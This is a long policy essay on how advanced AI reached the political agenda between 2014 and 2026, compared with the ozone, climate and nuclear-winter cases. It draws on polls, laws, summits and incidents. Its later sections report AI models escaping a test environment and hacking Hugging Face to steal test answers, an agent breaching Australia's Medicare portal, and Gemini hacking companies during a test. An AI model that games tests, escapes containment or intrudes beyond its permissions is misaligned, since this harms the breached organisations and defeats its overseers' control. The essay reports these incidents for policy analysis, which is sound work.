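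WHO was similarly already revising its health regulations when SARS appeared, and UNEP had brought governments together on ozone before scientists discovered the hole. No such body was working on nuclear winter. Only the officials in charge of nuclear weapons could reduce the danger, and most of them believed the weapons prevented war.

Institutions can also block action. The American Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so just over a third of senators could have blocked the Kyoto Protocol.

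### The limits of four famous cases

All four warnings reached the news, which is partly why historians have studied them. Nobody has a list of the expert warnings that journalists ignored, so we cannot tell from these four cases how often expert warnings reach the news. The four cases also leave out most false alarms. The early warning that supersonic aircraft would destroy much of the ozone layer looked weaker a few years later, after Congress had cancelled the American project. A fair test of whether governments respond well to experts would count such mistakes as well as the warnings that proved right.

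The four cases are also not independent, and may amount to only two or three separate tests. Mazur and Lee (1993), in *Sounding the Global Alarm*, found that several environmental stories reached the news at about the same time in the late 1980s and drew attention to one another. The Wilson Quarterly's *Coping with Change* said in 1988 that headline writers had "rediscovered" ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect together that autumn. Many Americans could not tell the two apart. Some people were also involved in more than one case. Tolba promoted treaties on both ozone and climate, and Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Rowland and Molina for work on ozone, co-wrote the paper that started the research on nuclear winter. The Montreal Protocol then encouraged governments to try the same approach to climate.

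Most of the evidence, including the news counts, polls and cost estimates, comes from the United States, where opinion on climate is unusually divided and the rule for approving treaties is unusual. Europeans cared less about ozone in the 1970s and more about climate later, so a history based on British or German evidence might give public pressure a different role. Gallup polls and congressional hearings would be of little use for studying how a risk reaches the political agenda in China, which became the largest emitter of greenhouse gases.

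## How advanced AI reached the agenda, 2014 to 2026

Advanced AI went from a specialist worry to the subject of binding laws in about ten years. Nearly all of that change came after November 2022, when the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT, rather than a disaster, made most people pay attention.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

In the mid-1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to design better machines would quickly surpass human intelligence. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea from Good to later writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people might be unable to stop a system much more capable than themselves if its makers had given it the wrong goal. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar warnings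 that year. In January 2015 many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI safe.

Like the first official warning about climate change in 1965, these warnings led to research grants but hardly any policy. In October 2016 a White House report concluded that the long-term danger of superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. Officials cared more about systems already in use. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 set rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and policing, but none specifically for the most capable models.

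### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Anyone could try it and judge the technology for themselves instead of relying on scientists or journalists. The launch fits part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it was sudden and officials learned of it at the same time as the public. But it did little immediate harm, and experts disagreed about whether it revealed a greater danger.

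People who had worried about AI for years made use of the attention. On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a charity, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, another charity, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

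No leading company adopted the pause proposed in the March letter, but public concern about AI still rose. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI went from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The surveys cannot separate the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT, which many people were by then using at work or school.

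The letters had a clearer effect on politicians. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the May statement in a speech, and by then the British government was preparing a summit on the most capable models.

### Summits and declarations

In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. They all signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it did not oblige them to prevent that harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models, and governments commissioned a regular scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and modelled loosely on the IPCC's reports.

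At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. By the third, in Paris in February 2025, the emphasis had moved to economic opportunity. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, and both later removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

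The summits put advanced AI on the political agenda of many governments at once, whereas climate change took much longer to get there. They also led to the creation of bodies that still test models, but they produced no binding measures.

### The first binding measures

| Measure | Adopted | Main duties for developers of the largest models | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Report safety tests to the federal government | 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
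| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | Test for and reduce "systemic" risks; report serious incidents | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | January 2027 |

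The European Union could act quickly because it already had a bill in progress. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed strict rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these rules with voluntary codes. Under the compromise, every developer must document its model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The heavier duties in the table apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The EU's response is a good example of Kingdon's policy window, although officials had drafted the bill for a somewhat different problem.

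Later changes to the Act mostly affected parts other than the duties for general-purpose models. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had come into force. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but not those for general-purpose models, which had already begun. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, starting December 2, 2026.

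In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a less strict law that relies on disclosure. It covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A company that breaks it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

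Congress has passed no comparable law. Its main AI vote came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then tried to restrain the states with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to challenge state laws that impede American leadership in AI and threatened to withhold federal infrastructure money, according to *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026).

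The measures in the table require companies to look for dangers and report them, and the European rules also require companies to reduce the dangers they find. None of the measures limits how capable a model may be. They all came before any catastrophe, so they are further evidence that governments can legislate on the basis of a forecast, at least when compliance costs fairly little.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the Medicare breach

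In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because the model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. It gave access to selected organisations so they could fix their own software. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On June 9 Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards.

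The company imposed the restriction voluntarily and could reverse it. The restriction also seems not to have changed public opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed Americans in the spring and again in August, and found their expectations of AI and their views on regulation "essentially unchanged". Neither survey measured the views of officials or security specialists, who had the most reason to pay attention.

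The second event did more direct harm. In June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). As the headline indicates, the government responded by planning tighter rules, which were not yet binding. The breach therefore moved AI up the Australian political agenda.

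The breach became public around the same time as other reports of agents misbehaving. Fortune counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Quinnipiac University's pollsters referred to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" when presenting their September results, but no survey isolates the effect of the Medicare case.

### What Americans say they worry about

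Two polls from late September 2026 cover public opinion on AI most fully: Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), for the AP-NORC research centre, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table also includes a question about technology in general that YouGov asked in March.

| Pollster | What people were answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
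| Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so? | 52% people, 33% agents |
| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| YouGov | How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | 14% very, 26% somewhat |

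Quinnipiac found 73 percent of respondents concerned, while YouGov found 41 percent. The questions were similar, but the differences in wording matter, because someone can be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival without expecting that any technology "will cause" extinction. The polls were also six months apart, with a run of alarming news in between, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

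News reports can widen such differences. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day and were apparently about the same poll. In the second report, about two-thirds of people see a moderate risk, which is milder than fear.

Most people who want action would prefer to slow AI development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac found 47 percent in favour of slowing down and 30 percent in favour of stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a similar preference, along with optimism about AI's contribution to science.

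More people worry about privacy, misinformation and children than about extinction. In the Annenberg survey, Americans were most pessimistic about AI's effect on personal privacy, with a net score of −63 points, followed by children's safety online at −50 and jobs at −46. In YouGov's March survey, again on technology in general, 84 percent were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 79 percent about children's development. About half as many were concerned about the end of the human race.

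Worry about jobs has grown faster than any other AI concern that pollsters have tracked over time. According to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in March 2026, up from 56 percent in April 2025, and the share of people who feared for their own job rose from 21 to 30 percent. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern has kept rising among young adults. The Argument, a political magazine, found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are the most exposed to AI so far.

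The sharpest recent change in opinion concerns data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need and that use a lot of electricity. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points between Annenberg's two surveys, to 61 percent, while opinion on AI itself barely moved. In March, 72 percent of opponents cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). A data centre is a local and visible project that residents can ask a council to refuse, an option they don't have with an AI model.

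### Worry is not priority

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But such questions let people call everything important, and polls that make voters choose give different results.

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the November elections named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI, which was probably the top issue for far fewer. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) shows the economy, health care and the war with Iran leading the list in late October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026)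 describes a survey in which AI came well behind the cost of living.

Candidates still talked about AI often, mostly about its effects on household budgets, jobs and children. In Pennsylvania, a July poll found that 56 percent of voters approved of Governor Josh Shapiro's overall performance, but only 24 percent approved of his handling of data centres. In August he announced what he called the country's strictest guardrails for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he and his Republican opponent each ran advertisements attacking the other's earlier support for data centres. Public pressure clearly changed a politician's position on AI in this case, though the pressure had nothing to do with loss of control.

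Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favour safety rules did well. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda from January 2027, with hearings and subpoenas. The elections have changed who controls the political agenda, but any new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

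### How the parties began to divide

In December 2021, before ChatGPT's release and when few politicians had a settled view of AI, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 American state legislators. They received replies from 129 offices in 44 states. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about the problem. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference by party. When asked to choose, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than something innovators could easily deal with.

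Democrats and Republicans disagreed about remedies. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats chose formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight or self-regulation. They also disagreed about police use of AI, which touched on an older dispute. Fifty-one percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

Jacobson and colleagues then compared debates over laws that three states had passed.

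| Law | What legislators argued about | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | First racial bias, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois 2021: employers who rely on AI to select interviewees | Reporting applicants' race to the state | Some Republicans against |
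| Colorado 2021: insurers' use of AI | Racial discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado 2022: facial recognition by police and schools | Several risks, including discrimination | Some Republicans in favour |

Four things could divide legislators by party: how people defined the problem, how strict the proposed remedy was, who lobbied, and which existing policy area the bill fell into. The Idaho bill illustrates the first. Its Republican sponsor initially presented the problem as racial bias, met resistance, and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. Nobody voted against the remaining requirement to open the software to public inspection.

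The lobbying in Idaho was also unusual. The software threatened bail bond companies because it could lead judges to release more defendants without bail, and the industry's trade association helped draft the law. In Colorado, insurers and chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 bill, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academic testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, the police were not united against it, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance law voted for it.

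The study's response rate was only about 2 percent, and Republicans were overrepresented. Its cases include only laws that passed, and none concerned catastrophic risk. The study is therefore better evidence of how division can start than of how far it has gone.

Later figures suggest that a political divide has started to form. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Denford and colleagues also found that the states most active on AI legislation were mostly Democratic, and younger or richer than average.

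Cues from political leaders are a plausible cause of the division. Trump resisted calls for a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, while Democrats such as Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded mandatory safeguards. But liberals may also have grown more worried because they distrust the administration responsible for overseeing the technology, and two poll readings taken three years apart are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The division is still shallow. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities in both parties said AI was developing too fast (54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats), and 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle it well.

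### Company leaders who warn about their own product

The chemical companies denied for more than a decade that CFCs were dangerous, whereas the heads of the main AI companies signed the extinction statement within months of ChatGPT's success. By September 2026 some were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

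In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. Warnings from these leaders ought to be persuasive because they go against the leaders' own commercial interest. People may believe the warnings despite this distrust, especially if they confirm what people already suspect, but they may also conclude that the leaders are advertising how powerful their products are.

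The companies' conduct gives some support to the sceptics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for regulation in May 2023, but the company opposed California's strict bill the following year. Anthropic viewed that bill more favourably after it was amended, and endorsed the milder SB 53. This record shows that a company's general call for regulation is weak evidence of which laws it will accept. It does not prove that the warnings were insincere, because companies can have honest objections to a particular law.

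OpenAI's latest proposal, made on November 30, 2026, is more specific. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, the limits would be set using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that developers could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. The proposal is not binding so far, and it is too recent to have measurably affected opinion or law.

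Independent scientists could be more trusted messengers, but they disagree in public. For *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast and break down the reasoning behind each. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They then paired opposing conclusions by different speakers. The two conclusions contradicted each other outright in 82 percent of the pairs on existential risk, compared with 37 percent of those on jobs.

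Both sides mostly accepted the same current facts and regarded extinction as unacceptable. They differed over forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests on one podcast are not a sample of experts, so the numbers do not measure how opinion divides in the field. But this kind of disagreement means that a legislator who asks for the scientific view can hear two confident and incompatible answers. There is no equivalent of the balloon measurements that settled whether CFCs reached the stratosphere.

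### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics think the warnings serve AI companies' interests. Writing for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the warnings with the tobacco industry's tactics in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He argues that while tobacco companies asked for more research into a harm that already existed, AI companies point to a future catastrophe to make discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information seem minor, and to make it seem that only the makers of the technology can control it. He notes that von der Leyen praised the companies' voluntary rules moments after quoting the extinction statement.

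Oldenburg and Papyshev argue more broadly that each camp in the AI debate treats the future as more or less fixed and so narrows the choices that governments consider. They compared a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop without restraint, and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harm. A comparison of three texts can show how people argue, but not what legislators did as a result.

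The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from immediate harm is the easiest to test, and the evidence is against it. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were already more worried about immediate harm than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harm. This fits the polls of 2026, in which Americans were still most pessimistic about privacy, children and jobs after three years of prominent talk about extinction.

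There is little evidence that talk of extinction drew money or legislation away from AI's other harms either. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most capable models. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million, more than twice its previous grant and for a shorter period. Protecting individuals and preventing deception were among the main subjects of the 385 state AI bills that Denford and colleagues counted. Nothing suggests that these efforts shrank, though they could have been larger without the talk of extinction.

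The critics have a better case about particular meetings and laws. At Bletchley, three of the four sessions on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with democracy, rights and fairness. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus delayed rules that address present harm in hiring, lending and similar uses, but left the duties on catastrophic risk in place. But the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech. It justified the delay by citing the cost to business and the lack of finished technical standards, and did not argue that extinction was more important.

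## What the earlier cases imply for advanced AI

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had not intended the attack. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models carried out tens of thousands of actions to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

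In AI debates, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a much larger future danger believable. Some experts had long thought governments would not regulate AI strictly until they saw one.

### Would a warning shot bring regulation?

The argument is that officials find it hard to justify rules that cost money now to prevent a harm nobody has seen. After an incident, people can picture the danger, and they know that everyone else has heard of it too. Politicians can then present a new rule as a response to a failure rather than to a forecast. People also become willing to discuss measures that had looked impossible, such as compulsory audits.

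The response to the Hugging Face attack partly supports this argument. Within two days, members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a separate bill requiring outside security audits (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). In September, six companies signed a White House accord promising several layers of controls and audits. The European Union's AI Office opened an investigation. But the accord is voluntary, and as of November 30 no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

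The attack moved AI up the political agenda, as Birkland's theory would predict. It has not yet produced a federal law, but four months is too short a time to call that a failure.

More harmful incidents had drawn less reaction. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, from August 2026, describes a hacker who used the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The hacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims, but few journalists or policymakers took notice. The essay suggests that the July attack got more attention partly because OpenAI stressed that it was serious, whereas little-known security firms had reported the Mexican one. That is plausible, but in July the models also acted without human direction and exploited a previously unknown software flaw, so the comparison does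 not show how much of the attention was due to who reported the attack.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

A warning shot might lead one country to regulate its own companies, but developers in other countries could carry on. Four earlier events suggest five conditions that make an international agreement more likely.

| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Chernobyl, 1986 | COVID-19, 2020 |
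|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution able to run the talks | Yes: International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes: UNEP | Yes: IAEA | Yes: WHO, though weak |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Not until 1988 | Yes | No: disputed origin |
| Harm across borders | No | Expected | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned politics | No | Yes, by 1987 | Yes | No |
| Ready solutions | For the United States only | Partly | Yes | Partly |
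| Result | No treaty | Montreal Protocol after 28 months | Two conventions within five months | Agreement adopted after five years, not yet in force |

The two nuclear accidents make the most useful comparison. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released very little radiation and exposed weaknesses that the United States could fix alone. The explosion at Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. No treaty required a country to warn its neighbours. The IAEA had technical experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so governments could quickly agree on separate conventions on early notification and assistance.

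American nuclear companies responded to Three Mile Island by founding an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the industry copied this model worldwide after Chernobyl.

Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter most. Governments do not need all five to act, since they signed the ozone treaty before scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole and before most substitutes were on sale. The Chernobyl conventions required little of governments, which had to share information and help one another but not close any reactors. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding plan.

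Advanced AI currently meets few of the conditions. No international body has the IAEA's combination of technical staff, legal experience and members from rival powers. Attribution was easy in July because OpenAI disclosed what its models had done. It would be much harder if someone used AI to help design a pathogen, as the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests. Governments could draw on existing proposals for audits and incident reports, but they have no agreed way to limit what a model can do.

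Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19 in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House. They think a crisis might make possible action that is not feasible now, but would not guarantee it. In 2008 banks were failing in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks already had the power to respond. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its own defences afterwards, but there was little international response because no institution had the authority to lead one.

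Chatham House therefore expects most from a crisis that hurts all the major powers about equally, in a field such as finance where experts already have standing. The July attack fit this description poorly because an American company's models had harmed another company, which gave China little reason to feel equally threatened.

Chatham House's main advice is to draft agreements in advance. Its example is an American-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol on HFCs, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The draft was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. Drafting early fits Kingdon's theory, and it also guards against a frightened government adopting whatever proposal is at hand. Chatham House believes that crises often lead to some form of governance, but not reliably to good governance.

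### How a warning shot could fail

People may misread an accident caused by AI. Suppose an AI system that controls hospital equipment caused deaths in several cities. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and the public might lose interest before investigators found the common cause. People may also get used to incidents that get worse gradually.

People can draw opposite policy conclusions from the same event, even when its cause is clear. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said after the attack that defenders needed AI models without restrictions, because the safeguards on leading commercial models had blocked his company's attempts to analyse the intrusion. It had used a freely available Chinese model instead. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict such models. Supporters of disarmament and supporters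 of missile defence had likewise both cited nuclear winter.

An event terrible enough to convince everyone may also come too late. It could itself be the catastrophe, or it could leave governments as busy with relief as COVID-19 did while AI development continued. Nobody knows how much time would separate a convincing incident from an irreversible one, or whether there would be any interval between them.

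A warning shot could even make countries compete harder. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Americans had paid little attention to earlier signs of Soviet progress, but many now feared that a rocket able to launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear weapon. Within a year Congress passed a law putting large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was triple its earlier level. The shock started a race to develop space technology. A frightening demonstration of AI could have the same effect if each government mainly fears that a rival will get ahead.

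*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports this worry with a mathematical model of two developers racing to build human-level AI. In the model, a disaster costs both developers the same amount, whichever of them causes it. In simplified form, a developer's advantage from being first is

V + (p₁ − p₂) × D

where V is the value of winning, D is the cost of a disaster, and p₁ and p₂ are the developer's estimates of the chance that its own system and its rival's would be safe. If it thinks the two systems are equally safe, the second term is zero, so a warning shot that raises D changes nothing. If it trusts itself more, a higher D gives it a stronger reason to hurry. With V at 10 and a difference of 0.1 between the estimates, doubling D from 50 to 100 raises the advantage from 15 to 20.

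In the model, a warning shot slows the race only if it leads governments to change the rewards, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause. The model also assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing. Several companies now sell competing AI systems, so the pressure to be first may be weaker than the model assumes.

### Who could deliver a trusted warning?

Officials had little reason to distrust most of the people who influenced ozone policy, but AI has fewer such messengers. Its leading experts disagree about the largest risks, and some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell the technology. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it wanted complicated rules that smaller rivals could not meet.

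Commercial interests also affect people who play down the risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research suggesting that most academic computer scientists have at some time worked for large technology companies or received money from them. An official who dislikes a conclusion can therefore usually find a financial reason to doubt the person who reached it.

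A company is more believable when it admits a specific failure, since the admission invites investigations and lawsuits. But governments cannot count on companies to admit failures promptly. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

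A scientific panel like the IPCC might help. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains how the IPCC earns trust:

- Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the panel chooses authors with a range of countries and disciplines in mind.
- The authors work towards agreement through discussion, not votes.
- When they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and may set out the competing interpretations.
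- Outside reviewers check several drafts.

Bommasani thinks the international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio summarises the evidence well but has no comparable process for reaching agreement. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise one. The conference depends heavily on funding from AI companies. He considers this problem manageable, but a sceptical politician might not. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI inspired by the IPCC.

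The IPCC's record suggests modest expectations for a similar body on AI. Its first report gave governments reasons both to act and to wait, and it has published only six full assessments since 1988, while AI models change within months. The experts who most directly influenced ozone policy answered narrower questions, such as whether CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole. Independent testers could similarly establish, and quickly, what a particular AI model did and which safeguards failed. Their findings would not settle whether AI could cause human extinction, but they would be harder to dismiss as speculation or advertising.

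### Extinction, or jobs and children?

Campaigners also have to choose which dangers to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

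Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent. Weapons of mass destruction came next. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

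Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and pay more attention to dangers that resemble something in their own lives. Parents, for example, can imagine a chatbot harming their child much more easily than they can imagine an AI takeover.

The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether they would act on them. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, and seldom saw a reason for political action. The test also predated the incidents of 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less remote. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, though the result is consistent with polls by others.

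There is a good case for starting with nearer harms. More people care about them, and their concern can lead to laws that legislators later extend to larger dangers, as happened with the EU's AI Act. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* also argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than a sudden nuclear war, in that its effects are uncertain and spread from one system to another. It argues that disinformation and polarisation are already causing such disruption.

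The main argument against this approach is that laws tend to address the harm that prompted them. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill led to double hulls on tankers, not to limits on burning oil. Voters alarmed about jobs or chatbots might get retraining schemes and age limits, which would do nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer's control. Ozone campaigners did not face this problem, because cutting CFCs reduced both skin cancer and damage to the atmosphere.

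The best message also depends on the audience. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed national security officials without any public campaign. Warnings of catastrophe may work better with them than with most voters, especially with a demonstration.

### Is there an equivalent of the CFC substitute?

Substitutes for CFCs made regulation easier because people could keep their refrigerators and deodorants. An equivalent for AI would have to provide most of the benefits of a highly capable model without the danger. Nobody has one. Several measures could do part of the job:

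- **Reports, audits and published safety plans** cost little, but they leave the product as it is.
- **Stronger barriers around a model** could let companies keep using it, but the models that attacked Hugging Face had got past a series of barriers.
- **Specialised systems** built for a single task might replace some uses, but customers value general models partly because one model can do so many jobs.
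- **A method of proving that a capable model is safe** would come closest. After the July attack Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests models for AI developers, called it clear evidence that society does not yet know how to build such agents fully safely.

Some firms could gain from stricter rules. Auditors and security companies would get more customers. The leading developers could afford paperwork that might burden a new competitor, and several have already promised to do the required risk assessments. Developers that keep their models private might also gain from restrictions on freely downloadable ones. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have called for more oversight. These potential gains may be part of the reason, though the companies may also believe what they say about the danger.

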